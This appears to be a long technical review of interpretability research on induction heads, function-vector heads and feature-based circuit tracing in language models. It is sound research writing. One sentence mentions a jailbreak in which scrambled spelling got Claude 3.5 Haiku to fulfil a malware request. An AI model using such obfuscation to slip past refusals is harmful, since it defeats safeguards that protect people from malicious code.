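Researchers often test in-context learning with few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples of a task followed by a new case. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested whether this ability depends on induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching on random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads.

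In one task, the model has to label sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and sequences without this repetition as "Bar". In another, it has to label pairs of a fruit and an animal as "Foo" and pairs of a piece of furniture and a profession as "Bar". Guessing would give 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was as follows:

| Task and model | Full model | 1% random heads removed | 1% induction heads removed | 3% induction heads removed |
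|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 85.9% | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Repetition, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 99.3% | 96.2% | 69.4% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 94.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% |

The drop of 31.6 percentage points in the first row is the largest that removing 1% of heads caused in any task. The word pairs are the better test of matching by meaning, because the examples never contain the words of the new case. On these pairs, removing 1% of heads had little effect with ten examples, but with five it lowered each model's score by 10 or 11 points.

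Crosbie and Shutova found similar effects in ordinary language tasks. They measured how much the model gained from ten examples instead of none. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1% of heads, chosen from the induction heads, reduced this gain by 63.8% on the task of separating subjective from objective sentences, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. In sentiment analysis the gain disappeared, but in hate-speech detection removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

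In another experiment, they left the heads in place but blocked part of their attention. In the word-pair tasks, no token could attend to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of its own category. In the letter tasks, the block covered labels, line breaks and colons. This often did about as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it usually did more. The heads' effect therefore depends largely on attending to these positions. But the block stops a head from reading earlier labels no matter how it selects them, so the experiment doesn't show that the head selects them by induction.

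### Function-vector heads

Models can also use examples without copying an earlier label. If a prompt gives several words and their antonyms, some heads write a vector that represents the task of finding antonyms. Adding this vector to the residual stream in a prompt without useful examples can make the model produce antonyms. Researchers call the vector a function vector and the heads that write it function-vector heads.

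To test for these heads, the researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.

Feucht and colleagues compared these heads with concept heads on translation. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian prompt made Llama-2-7B translate the same German word into English instead of Russian. Moving the outputs of concept heads changed the word being translated but kept the output language. The two roles aren't fully separate, since the same head scored highest for both in each of the Llama models.

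Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy after removing heads.

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But the top function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Removing many heads with high induction scores will therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

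When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, but less than when they removed function-vector heads. They then repeated the test while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still lowered accuracy severely. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

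If a head both matches prefixes and writes function vectors, this control preserves both functions by sparing the head. The result therefore shows that heads specialised in induction contribute little to these tasks, but not whether mixed heads depend on prefix matching. One could test this by blocking only the prefix-matching attention in the mixed heads, a narrower block than Crosbie and Shutova's.

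Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. In the Pythia models, induction heads formed around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step toward learning the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether the heads combine induction with something else. If they did, the heads with low induction scores should have mattered less than they did.

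### Training for more copying, or for less

The experiments described so far change a model after training. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead tried to strengthen induction heads during training. They added snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, and did so less often as training went on. For comparison, they trained other models on only ordinary text with the same amount of compute. The snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers in the models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, but didn't consistently improve few-shot accuracy.

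Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on a set of few-shot tasks:

| Parameters | Ordinary text, induction heads | Ordinary text, random heads | Copy snippets, induction heads | Copy snippets, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
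| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt the models trained on ordinary text more than those trained with the snippets. Sabry and Belz conclude that the models trained on ordinary text rely more on a few important heads, and that the snippets create more redundant heads. Heads can therefore show strong signs of induction even when the model does not depend on them.

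The warning is sound, but the evidence is less clear than the paper suggests. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the order reverses at 0.5 billion parameters, with a drop of 14.1 points for the model trained with snippets and 10.4 for the model trained on ordinary text. At 1 billion, the model trained on ordinary text relied more on its induction heads, but it also had higher induction scores in the layers where they first peaked. A model with many spare induction heads may also depend on induction without depending on any particular head.

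Among Saldaña Ulloa's eight small released models, those with a higher top induction score tended to gain more from context, a measure of in-context learning. The rank correlation was 0.57, but eight models are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.14).

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to suppress copying instead. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on ordinary text but ignored its errors on every token that completed a two-token sequence already present in the context. This affected 31.7% of the training tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Ignoring the same number of random positions had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps, so training on fewer tokens can't by itself explain the drop.

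The model without the copying signal had only one head with a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model. Yet it did about as well on 34 few-shot tasks that require producing something new, such as the capital of a country, averaging 19.5% accuracy against 20.6%. When the researchers left out examples with the same answer as the new case, it scored higher than the normal model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Some of the normal model's accuracy had apparently come from copying answers. Function-vector heads and concept heads still formed in the model without the copying signal.

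These accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, but a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Some copying survived, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without any induction heads.

### What the studies measure

All these studies refer to "in-context learning", but they don't measure the same thing:

| Study | Measure | Can the model copy the answer from the prompt? | Spares function-vector heads when removing induction heads? |
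|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Drop in loss between the 50th and 500th token | Often | No |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Few-shot classification | Yes, the labels are in the examples | No |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Few-shot tasks, and the drop in loss | For some tasks | Yes, in the main comparison |
| Sabry and Belz | Few-shot tasks | For some tasks | No |
| Şahin and colleagues | Few-shot tasks, and the drop in loss | Prevented in one version | Not applicable, since they changed the training |

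Olsson and colleagues knew of both meanings. They chose the drop in loss because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and noted that it can't isolate specific abilities. Nearly a third of the tokens in Şahin and colleagues' training data complete a repeated two-token sequence, so copying unsurprisingly has a large effect on an average over ordinary text.

On this measure, the later studies partly support Olsson and colleagues. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the drop in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Şahin and colleagues found that the normal model showed the familiar sudden improvement, while the model without the copying signal scored worse as training went on. When they counted only positions where copying couldn't produce the right token,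 the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly.

The two findings are compatible, because induction heads can account for much of the drop in loss while function-vector heads account for most of the accuracy on few-shot tasks. However, the later results contradict the broader idea that the heads we identify by testing whether they copy random tokens also account for most few-shot learning in large models.

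Crosbie and Shutova's results are harder to reconcile with Yin and Steinhardt's, because both concern few-shot accuracy. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A head can solve the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks by attending to the right label, while many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require a word that may not appear in the examples. The removal of mixed heads along with the induction heads in Crosbie and Shutova's experiment may explain the rest. Repeating that experiment without removing the top function-vector heads would separate these explanations. If accuracy on the letter patterns still fell to near chance, specialised induction heads would be essential for at least some few-shot learning.

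Yin and Steinhardt suggest that a model may need induction heads before it can develop function-vector heads, and propose testing this by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues came close to running this test, but function-vector heads still formed. The usual burst of strong induction heads is therefore probably unnecessary, though a few weak ones might be enough.

### Where the matched features come from

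None of these experiments shows that MLP layers build the features that abstract induction heads match. The researchers removed or replaced attention heads, or changed the training of the whole model. Sabry and Belz hypothesize that larger models may rely more on MLP layers and less on a few copying heads, but this hypothesis is about MLPs replacing the heads, not supplying them with features.

The most direct evidence suggests that attention builds the abstract features a model uses for induction. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3-70B groups of three random tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After two complete groups, the model had to finish a third made of new tokens, and it was correct 95% of the time. Ordinary induction can't solve this task, because the tokens in one group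 never occur in another.

Yang and colleagues describe three steps, each carried out by a different set of heads:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the third token of a group attend to the earlier copy of that token. They seem to bring back its place in the group instead of its identity.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the third position of the earlier groups and predict whether an A or a B comes next.
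3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that plays this role in the last group.

To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same token was an A in one and a B in the other. Moving the outputs of the relevant heads between the prompts shifted the model's answer towards the other rule. The symbol abstraction heads also produced similar outputs for different tokens with the same role.

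An attention head can detect the relation *same as the first token* without an MLP, by comparing a query at one position with a key at another. But MLP layers may still contribute to the result. When Yang and colleagues tested whole layers, they moved the attention and MLP outputs together, so the test can't separate their effects. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on an abstract-rule task also develop symbol abstraction heads. Training an attention-only version of such a model would show whether these heads can form without MLPs.

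Concept heads are more likely to depend on MLP layers. The meaning of "waxwing" isn't the sum of the meanings of "w", "ax" and "wing", so a nonlinear step probably has to combine the tokens, as early MLP layers seem to do for names. To test this, one could replace the MLP outputs at "wing" with those from another word that ends in the same token, such as "lapwing", while keeping the attention outputs fixed. If the concept heads then copied "lapwing", the MLPs would be supplying the meaning. If they still copied "waxwing", the meaning would have to come from the attention layers.

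Scale is the remaining alternative explanation for the abstraction in these heads. The translation and pattern-matching heads come from a 13-billion-parameter model, while the attention-only models in the same study have at most six layers. Concept heads also form in Şahin and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, so they don't require a very large model, but those models have MLPs too. Without an attention-only model of similar size and depth, we can't tell how much of the abstraction depends on MLPs and how much on having more layers and heads.

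## Tracing the circuit after replacing MLPs with sparse features

Path expansion could continue through an MLP layer if we knew what each neuron detects, but a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Since 2024, researchers have tried to avoid this problem by replacing each MLP layer with a trained substitute whose units are easier to describe.

### A substitute with readable units

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained such substitutes for GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. A transcoder is an MLP with one hidden layer that is much wider than the original but has only a few units active at a time. These units are its features. For an input x, the transcoder computes

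z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term makes the output resemble that of the original layer, and the second keeps most activations at zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Each feature reads the residual stream with one row of W_enc, its encoder vector, and writes to it with one column of W_dec, its decoder vector. Suppose feature i has activation zᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ, and feature j in a later layer has encoder vector wⱼ. Feature i then adds zᵢ (dᵢ · wⱼ) to the input of feature j. If zᵢ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.5. The activation varies with the text, but the dot product is fixed. If an attention head carries feature i's output from another position, we also multiply by the head's OV matrix and attention weight, as in path expansion.

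Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that sparsity makes a transcoder easier to trace through than an MLP, even though the transcoder contains a ReLU. Few features are active at once and most have a recognisable meaning, so we can usually state which earlier features turned a given one on. Dunefsky and colleagues tested how readable the features are by inspecting 50 random ones from a Pythia-410M transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

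The threshold is still there, however. For a feature that needs both "keep" and "in", like the neuron described earlier, we can list the two contributions exactly, but we can't tell from the list alone that removing either token turns the feature off. The sum is exact for this text, but we have to recompute it for any other.

Some transcoder features do detect pairs of tokens in this way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, such as 36 + 59. At the equals sign, they found a feature for additions in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which promotes answers that end in 5. When they reversed the activations of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers had ended in 9.

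They plotted the features' activity on all 10,000 additions of numbers below 100, including those where only one digit fits. Neo and colleagues' study of next-token neurons lacked this kind of evidence. But the addition feature is part of the MLPs' sparse replacement, and the original model may spread the same computation over many neurons.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Transcoders deal with the MLP's output but don't explain where a head attends. For that, we also have to write the head's input as a sum of features. Let dᵢ be the vector of a feature at the present position and fᵢ its activation, and let eⱼ and gⱼ be the same for a feature at an earlier position. The two residual streams are

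x_q = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + β + ε

x_k = Σⱼ gⱼ eⱼ + β′ + ε′

where β and β′ are constant vectors and ε and ε′ are whatever the features fail to capture. With M for the head's QK matrix, the attention score is

x_qᵀ M x_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ M eⱼ) + terms with β or β′ + terms with ε or ε′

Each term in the double sum pairs a query-side feature with a key-side feature. As before, this decomposition requires holding the normalization factor fixed. With rotary position encodings, M depends on the distance between the tokens.

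In the simplest case, the toy circuit, the query contains one feature, "the current token is A", and the key at B's position contains two, "the current token is B" and "the previous token was A". This gives two pairs of features, and the match comes from one of them, aᵀMPa. A larger model with 100 active features on each side has 10,000 pairs, and aᵀMPa may no longer be among the largest.

Errors in the query and key compound. If the features supply 90% of each, pairs of features make up only 81% of the attention score. Because softmax normalizes scores across positions, a term that is the same at every earlier position has no effect on the attention pattern.

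Ge and colleagues applied this to head 5.1, an induction head in GPT-2 Small. They trained a separate set of features for the word embeddings, each attention layer and each MLP layer, so they knew which layer each feature came from. In their example sentence, "WebM" occurs twice, and the head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M".

The feature pairs that contribute most to the attention score each combine a "Web" feature in the query with a feature in the key that indicates the previous token was "Web". The top two "Web" features come from the first two MLP layers. The top two previous-token features come from the third attention layer, mainly through what appears to be a previous-token head.

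This circuit matches the toy one, except that the current token enters the query through the MLPs' representation of it instead of its bare embedding, as the studies of copying heads suggested. The previous-token head's output reaches the induction head directly, although the three MLP layers between them could have rewritten it. Of the studies so far, this one comes closest to showing the direct term operating in a released model.

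Ge and colleagues used only one sentence, though, which they wrote for the purpose, and they don't report what share of the attention score comes from these pairs. The sentence also repeats "in WebM", so both "in" and "Web" match before the "M", but the pairs they describe involve only "Web".

The copied token also comes through the MLPs. One "M" feature from the first MLP layer supplied 35.0% of the activation of the feature that predicts "M". Seven other features, which mark the token as "M" or as a capital letter, supplied another 33.0%.

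### What induction heads write

One can also look for induction in an attention layer's output. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) does this for several models, including GELU-2L, a two-layer transformer with MLP layers. Among the models in these studies, GELU-2L is the closest to the two-layer attention-only model with MLPs added.

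The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the combined output of all heads in the second layer. One feature is active when induction would predict "board", that is, at the second occurrence of a token that "board" followed earlier. It isn't a general feature for predicting "board". On a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board", the feature stayed inactive until the researchers put "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

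One induction head, 1.6, accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation, mostly by reading earlier "board" tokens. When Kissane and colleagues removed the feature, 82% of the resulting rise in loss came from cases where "board" was the correct next token. The copying half of the toy circuit therefore reappears in this model nearly unchanged, but it is unclear whether the matching half does, because the researchers didn't explain how the heads' attention patterns arise.

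They then searched automatically for similar features for other tokens. Of 586 candidates, 450 passed a test for induction behaviour, compared with 3 in a control group. The 586 candidates made up about 5% of the features that were ever active.

In GPT-2 Small, the features helped explain why a model has several induction heads. Head 5.1's features were mostly about longer repeats, in which at least two tokens match before the one to copy. On random tokens, the head's attention to the correct position rose from below 0.3 when one token matched to above 0.7 when several did. Head 5.5's attention was already at 0.7 with a single match. On natural text with longer repeats, the researchers replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, leaving only one match. Head 5.1's attention to the correct position fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

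Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that both induction heads in their attention-only model used longer matches. The division of labour in GPT-2 Small may arise because it has more heads, so it isn't evidence that MLP layers have an effect.

The features also explain part of the circuit for indirect object identification, where an induction head at the second "John" attends to the "and" between the two names. Three features in the same layer mark whether a repeated name first appeared before or after "and". Copying "and" thus gives later heads the information about which of the two names was repeated.

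To test this, Kissane and colleagues took the two layers that contain induction heads and replaced their output with what they produce on altered sentences. Changing the names and adding filler text preserved 93% of the correct name's lead, as long as the repeated name kept its place relative to "and". Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43% of it.

### Restoring the reason for attending

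Ameisen and colleagues traced whole computations in large models using cross-layer transcoders, a type of transcoder whose features can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they held the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed and drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors, and each arrow gives the linear contribution of one node to another.

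Path expansion and the attribution graphs of March 2025 both hold attention patterns fixed, but only path expansion then explains those patterns, using the QK table. In one example of induction, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does worse here than the older analysis of two-layer models.

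*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added the missing step four months later. It lists the feature pairs that contribute to each attention score and computes how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph.

Information can pass between transcoder features several layers apart through an enormous number of combinations of heads. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues switched to sparse autoencoders that describe the residual stream after every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. This lets them explain attention, but the original MLP now lies between one set of features and the next, so contributions that pass through it lose the linearity they had with transcoders.

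In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to it both because it is a name and, more specifically, because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of about 3 to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

An earlier group of heads moves the information from "Aunt" to "Sally", as the previous-token head does in the toy circuit. But these heads seem to attend to tokens largely based on content. At a first name, they attend to a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis, though it must matter when a text contains several titles.

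A longer name separates the old match from the new one. If the text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". One pair of features matches "Mary" in the query with "the token after 'Mary'" in the key, which is the toy circuit's term. Another matches "name of an aunt or uncle" on both sides. The cross terms are weak. With invented numbers, the contributions to the score might be:

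| Feature in the query | Key: "the token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4 | 0 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 3 |

The score for "Sue" is then 7. An earlier "Mary Jones" who is not an aunt would give "Jones" only 4, and an earlier "Aunt Sally" would give "Sally" only 3. A position can attract some attention without both matches, but "Sue", which has both, gets about 20 times as much as "Jones". Kamath and colleagues mention other contributions besides the toy circuit, including a general preference for names.

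The second pair may depend on an MLP. Whether "Sally" is an aunt's name depends on both that word and the one before it, so the feature is a plausible case of m(b + Pa), the MLP's response to both tokens at once. We can't confirm this from the list of pairs, because the features describe the whole residual stream and we can't tell from them which layer wrote them. To check, one could trace the feature back through earlier layers, where each arrow splits into parts from attention, from the MLP and from what was already in the stream.

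### Models trained to have small circuits

All these methods analyze an ordinary model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models that are easier to analyze. They trained transformers with MLP layers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

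For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest set of components that could still perform the task when all other components were fixed at their average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
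2. In a later layer, a head uses the first neuron in its key and the second in its value. Its query is constant.
3. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, whichever kind it is, and copies its kind to the current position, where it determines the prediction.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It joins an attention head with two neurons, each of which responds only to the opening quotation mark and doesn't combine different tokens. The first MLP therefore again serves as a better embedding, and the rest of the circuit resembles a skip-trigram head. An attention-only model could do the same if its embedding already separated "is a quotation mark" from "is a double quotation mark".

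A second circuit is closer to induction, although Gao and colleagues don't call it that. The code first sets a variable named `current` to either an empty set or an empty string. When `current` appears again, the model has to predict `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. In layer 4, a head that attends to recent tokens copies the name `current` to the position of the value. In layer 6, another head at the later `current` matches the name with this copy and retrieves the value's type.

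This is K-composition between two heads, and the match uses the embedding of `current` on both sides, as in the toy model. The description includes no neurons. The second head retrieves a type, which then selects a different token, so the circuit does not simply copy. Gao and colleagues inferred this mechanism from the circuit's connections and are less certain of it than of the mechanism for quotation marks.

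The second circuit shows that a model with MLP layers can perform an induction-like task with nearly the same wiring as the toy model. It isn't representative of such models, because the sparse weights make a head less likely to read many features at once. This might be why the extra feature pairs in Haiku are absent here.

### How much the accounts leave out

Each group measured the completeness of its account in its own way:

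| Study and model | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, GELU-2L | Share of the second attention layer's benefit that remains when the autoencoder's output replaces it | 87% |
| Ge and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | Share of one induction feature's activation that comes from the eight sources they report | 68% |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | How often the model's top prediction stays the same when transcoders replace all MLPs | 50% |
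| Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Error in the reconstructed MLP outputs | 21.7% |
| Gao and colleagues, sparse models | Loss on the task that a pruned circuit has to reach | 0.15 |

These figures can't be ranked. The 87% compares the autoencoder with removing the layer's output altogether, which is a weak baseline. The 50% comes from prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, which are harder than average, and the test allows errors to build up from layer to layer. Gao and colleagues' circuit has no error terms because it consists of parts of the model itself and must do the task alone. If their loss is in nats, 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

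Attribution graphs avoid the 50% problem by adding the errors back in as extra nodes. The graph's output then matches the model's exactly, but only because the error nodes make up any difference. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, 37% traced back to the input tokens on the same prompt. For a prompt that scrambled the spelling of a malware request to get Haiku to fulfill it, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

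For induction, the most useful figure would be the share of the attention score that comes from pairs without an error term. Kamath and colleagues include the error terms in their formula but don't publish that share, so we can't compare their account of Haiku with the 35% that Redwood Research recovered for the simple induction account in an attention-only model.

### Whether the substitute works like the original

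A transcoder learns to produce the same outputs as an MLP, but it may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could behave differently on other inputs.

They also describe a prompt about capitals where the two probably differ. Features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the repeated steps with one feature that writes to all those layers at once. This makes the graph easier to read, but the graph is wrong if the original model does go back and forth between the city and the country.

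They responded by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original model and in the graph's version of it, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects became especially unreliable.

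These tests are stronger evidence for short steps in a graph than for long chains. They provide little evidence about induction, because the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed while changing the features. Kamath and colleagues' intervention on "Aunt Sally" does change attention, but it mainly confirms that one feature matters and doesn't test whether the listed pairs add up to the right attention score.

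A more convincing check is to use the features only to form a hypothesis, then test it without them. Kissane and colleagues did this twice, in their experiments on longer repeats and on the word "and". These experiments involve only texts, attention patterns and the outputs of whole layers, so the results would hold even if the autoencoder were a poor model of the attention layer.

The objection doesn't apply when we study a weight-sparse model for its own sake, because the model isn't standing in for another one, but it does apply when we use the sparse model to learn about ordinary models. In a first attempt to connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they edited how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became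 much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. A similar edit for a different task worked less well. This shows that the two models represent some of the same information, but they could still process it differently.

Gao and colleagues also note that fixing unused components at their average values is an imperfect test of a circuit, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

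### From one prompt to the weights

In an attention-only model, the weights show that MP matches tokens with themselves, which explains how the induction head finds "Sally", "board" or a random token it has never seen in that context. An attribution graph shows why the model predicted "Sally" after one sentence, but not whether the same heads would do the same for "Uncle Bob". Kamath and colleagues warn that the heads probably have other roles in other texts, and Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two unrelated things.

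Describing a model by features can also split a general rule into many specific features. The toy induction head applies one rule to all tokens, while the autoencoder for GELU-2L has one feature for "board" and hundreds of others for other words. Someone who saw only the features might not notice that a single mechanism produces them.

Larger dictionaries make this worse. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

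Feature methods also have weights that are the same for every text. The product dᵢ · wⱼ between two transcoder features is one example, and dᵢᵀ M eⱼ for a pair of features in an attention score is another, apart from the effect of rotary encodings. But with millions of features, many of these products are large by accident, between features that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many had nothing to do with games.

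Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together made the list much more sensible. The weighted list depends on the choice of texts as well as the model, and it misses cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

We can still make some statements about weights without any features. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Haiku, a commercial model, that check whether a statement is true. One group attends from a colour to an object when the colour is right, as from "yellow" to "banana", and another does so when the colour is wrong. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix were mostly positive in the first group and mostly negative in the second. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of eigenvalue test for matching.

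*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes another way to avoid listing pairs. It splits the space where a head compares queries with keys into a few directions at a time, and some of these directions correspond to categories of meaning. If one such direction in an induction head represented family members, it would describe the "aunt or uncle" match for all texts at once.

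Weight-sparse models come closest to a general account. The four components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit, so it might be possible to find the circuit without knowing the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the ordinary model Pythia-70M.

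But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the best models. For ordinary models, one could instead run Ge and colleagues' analysis of "WebM" on thousands of repeated passages. Because each feature in their analysis can be traced to the layer that wrote it, one could separately total the pairs whose key feature came straight from a previous-token head and those whose key feature came from an MLP. Averaging each total over the passages, and reporting the error terms too, would describe how the head usually finds its target, at least on that kind of text.
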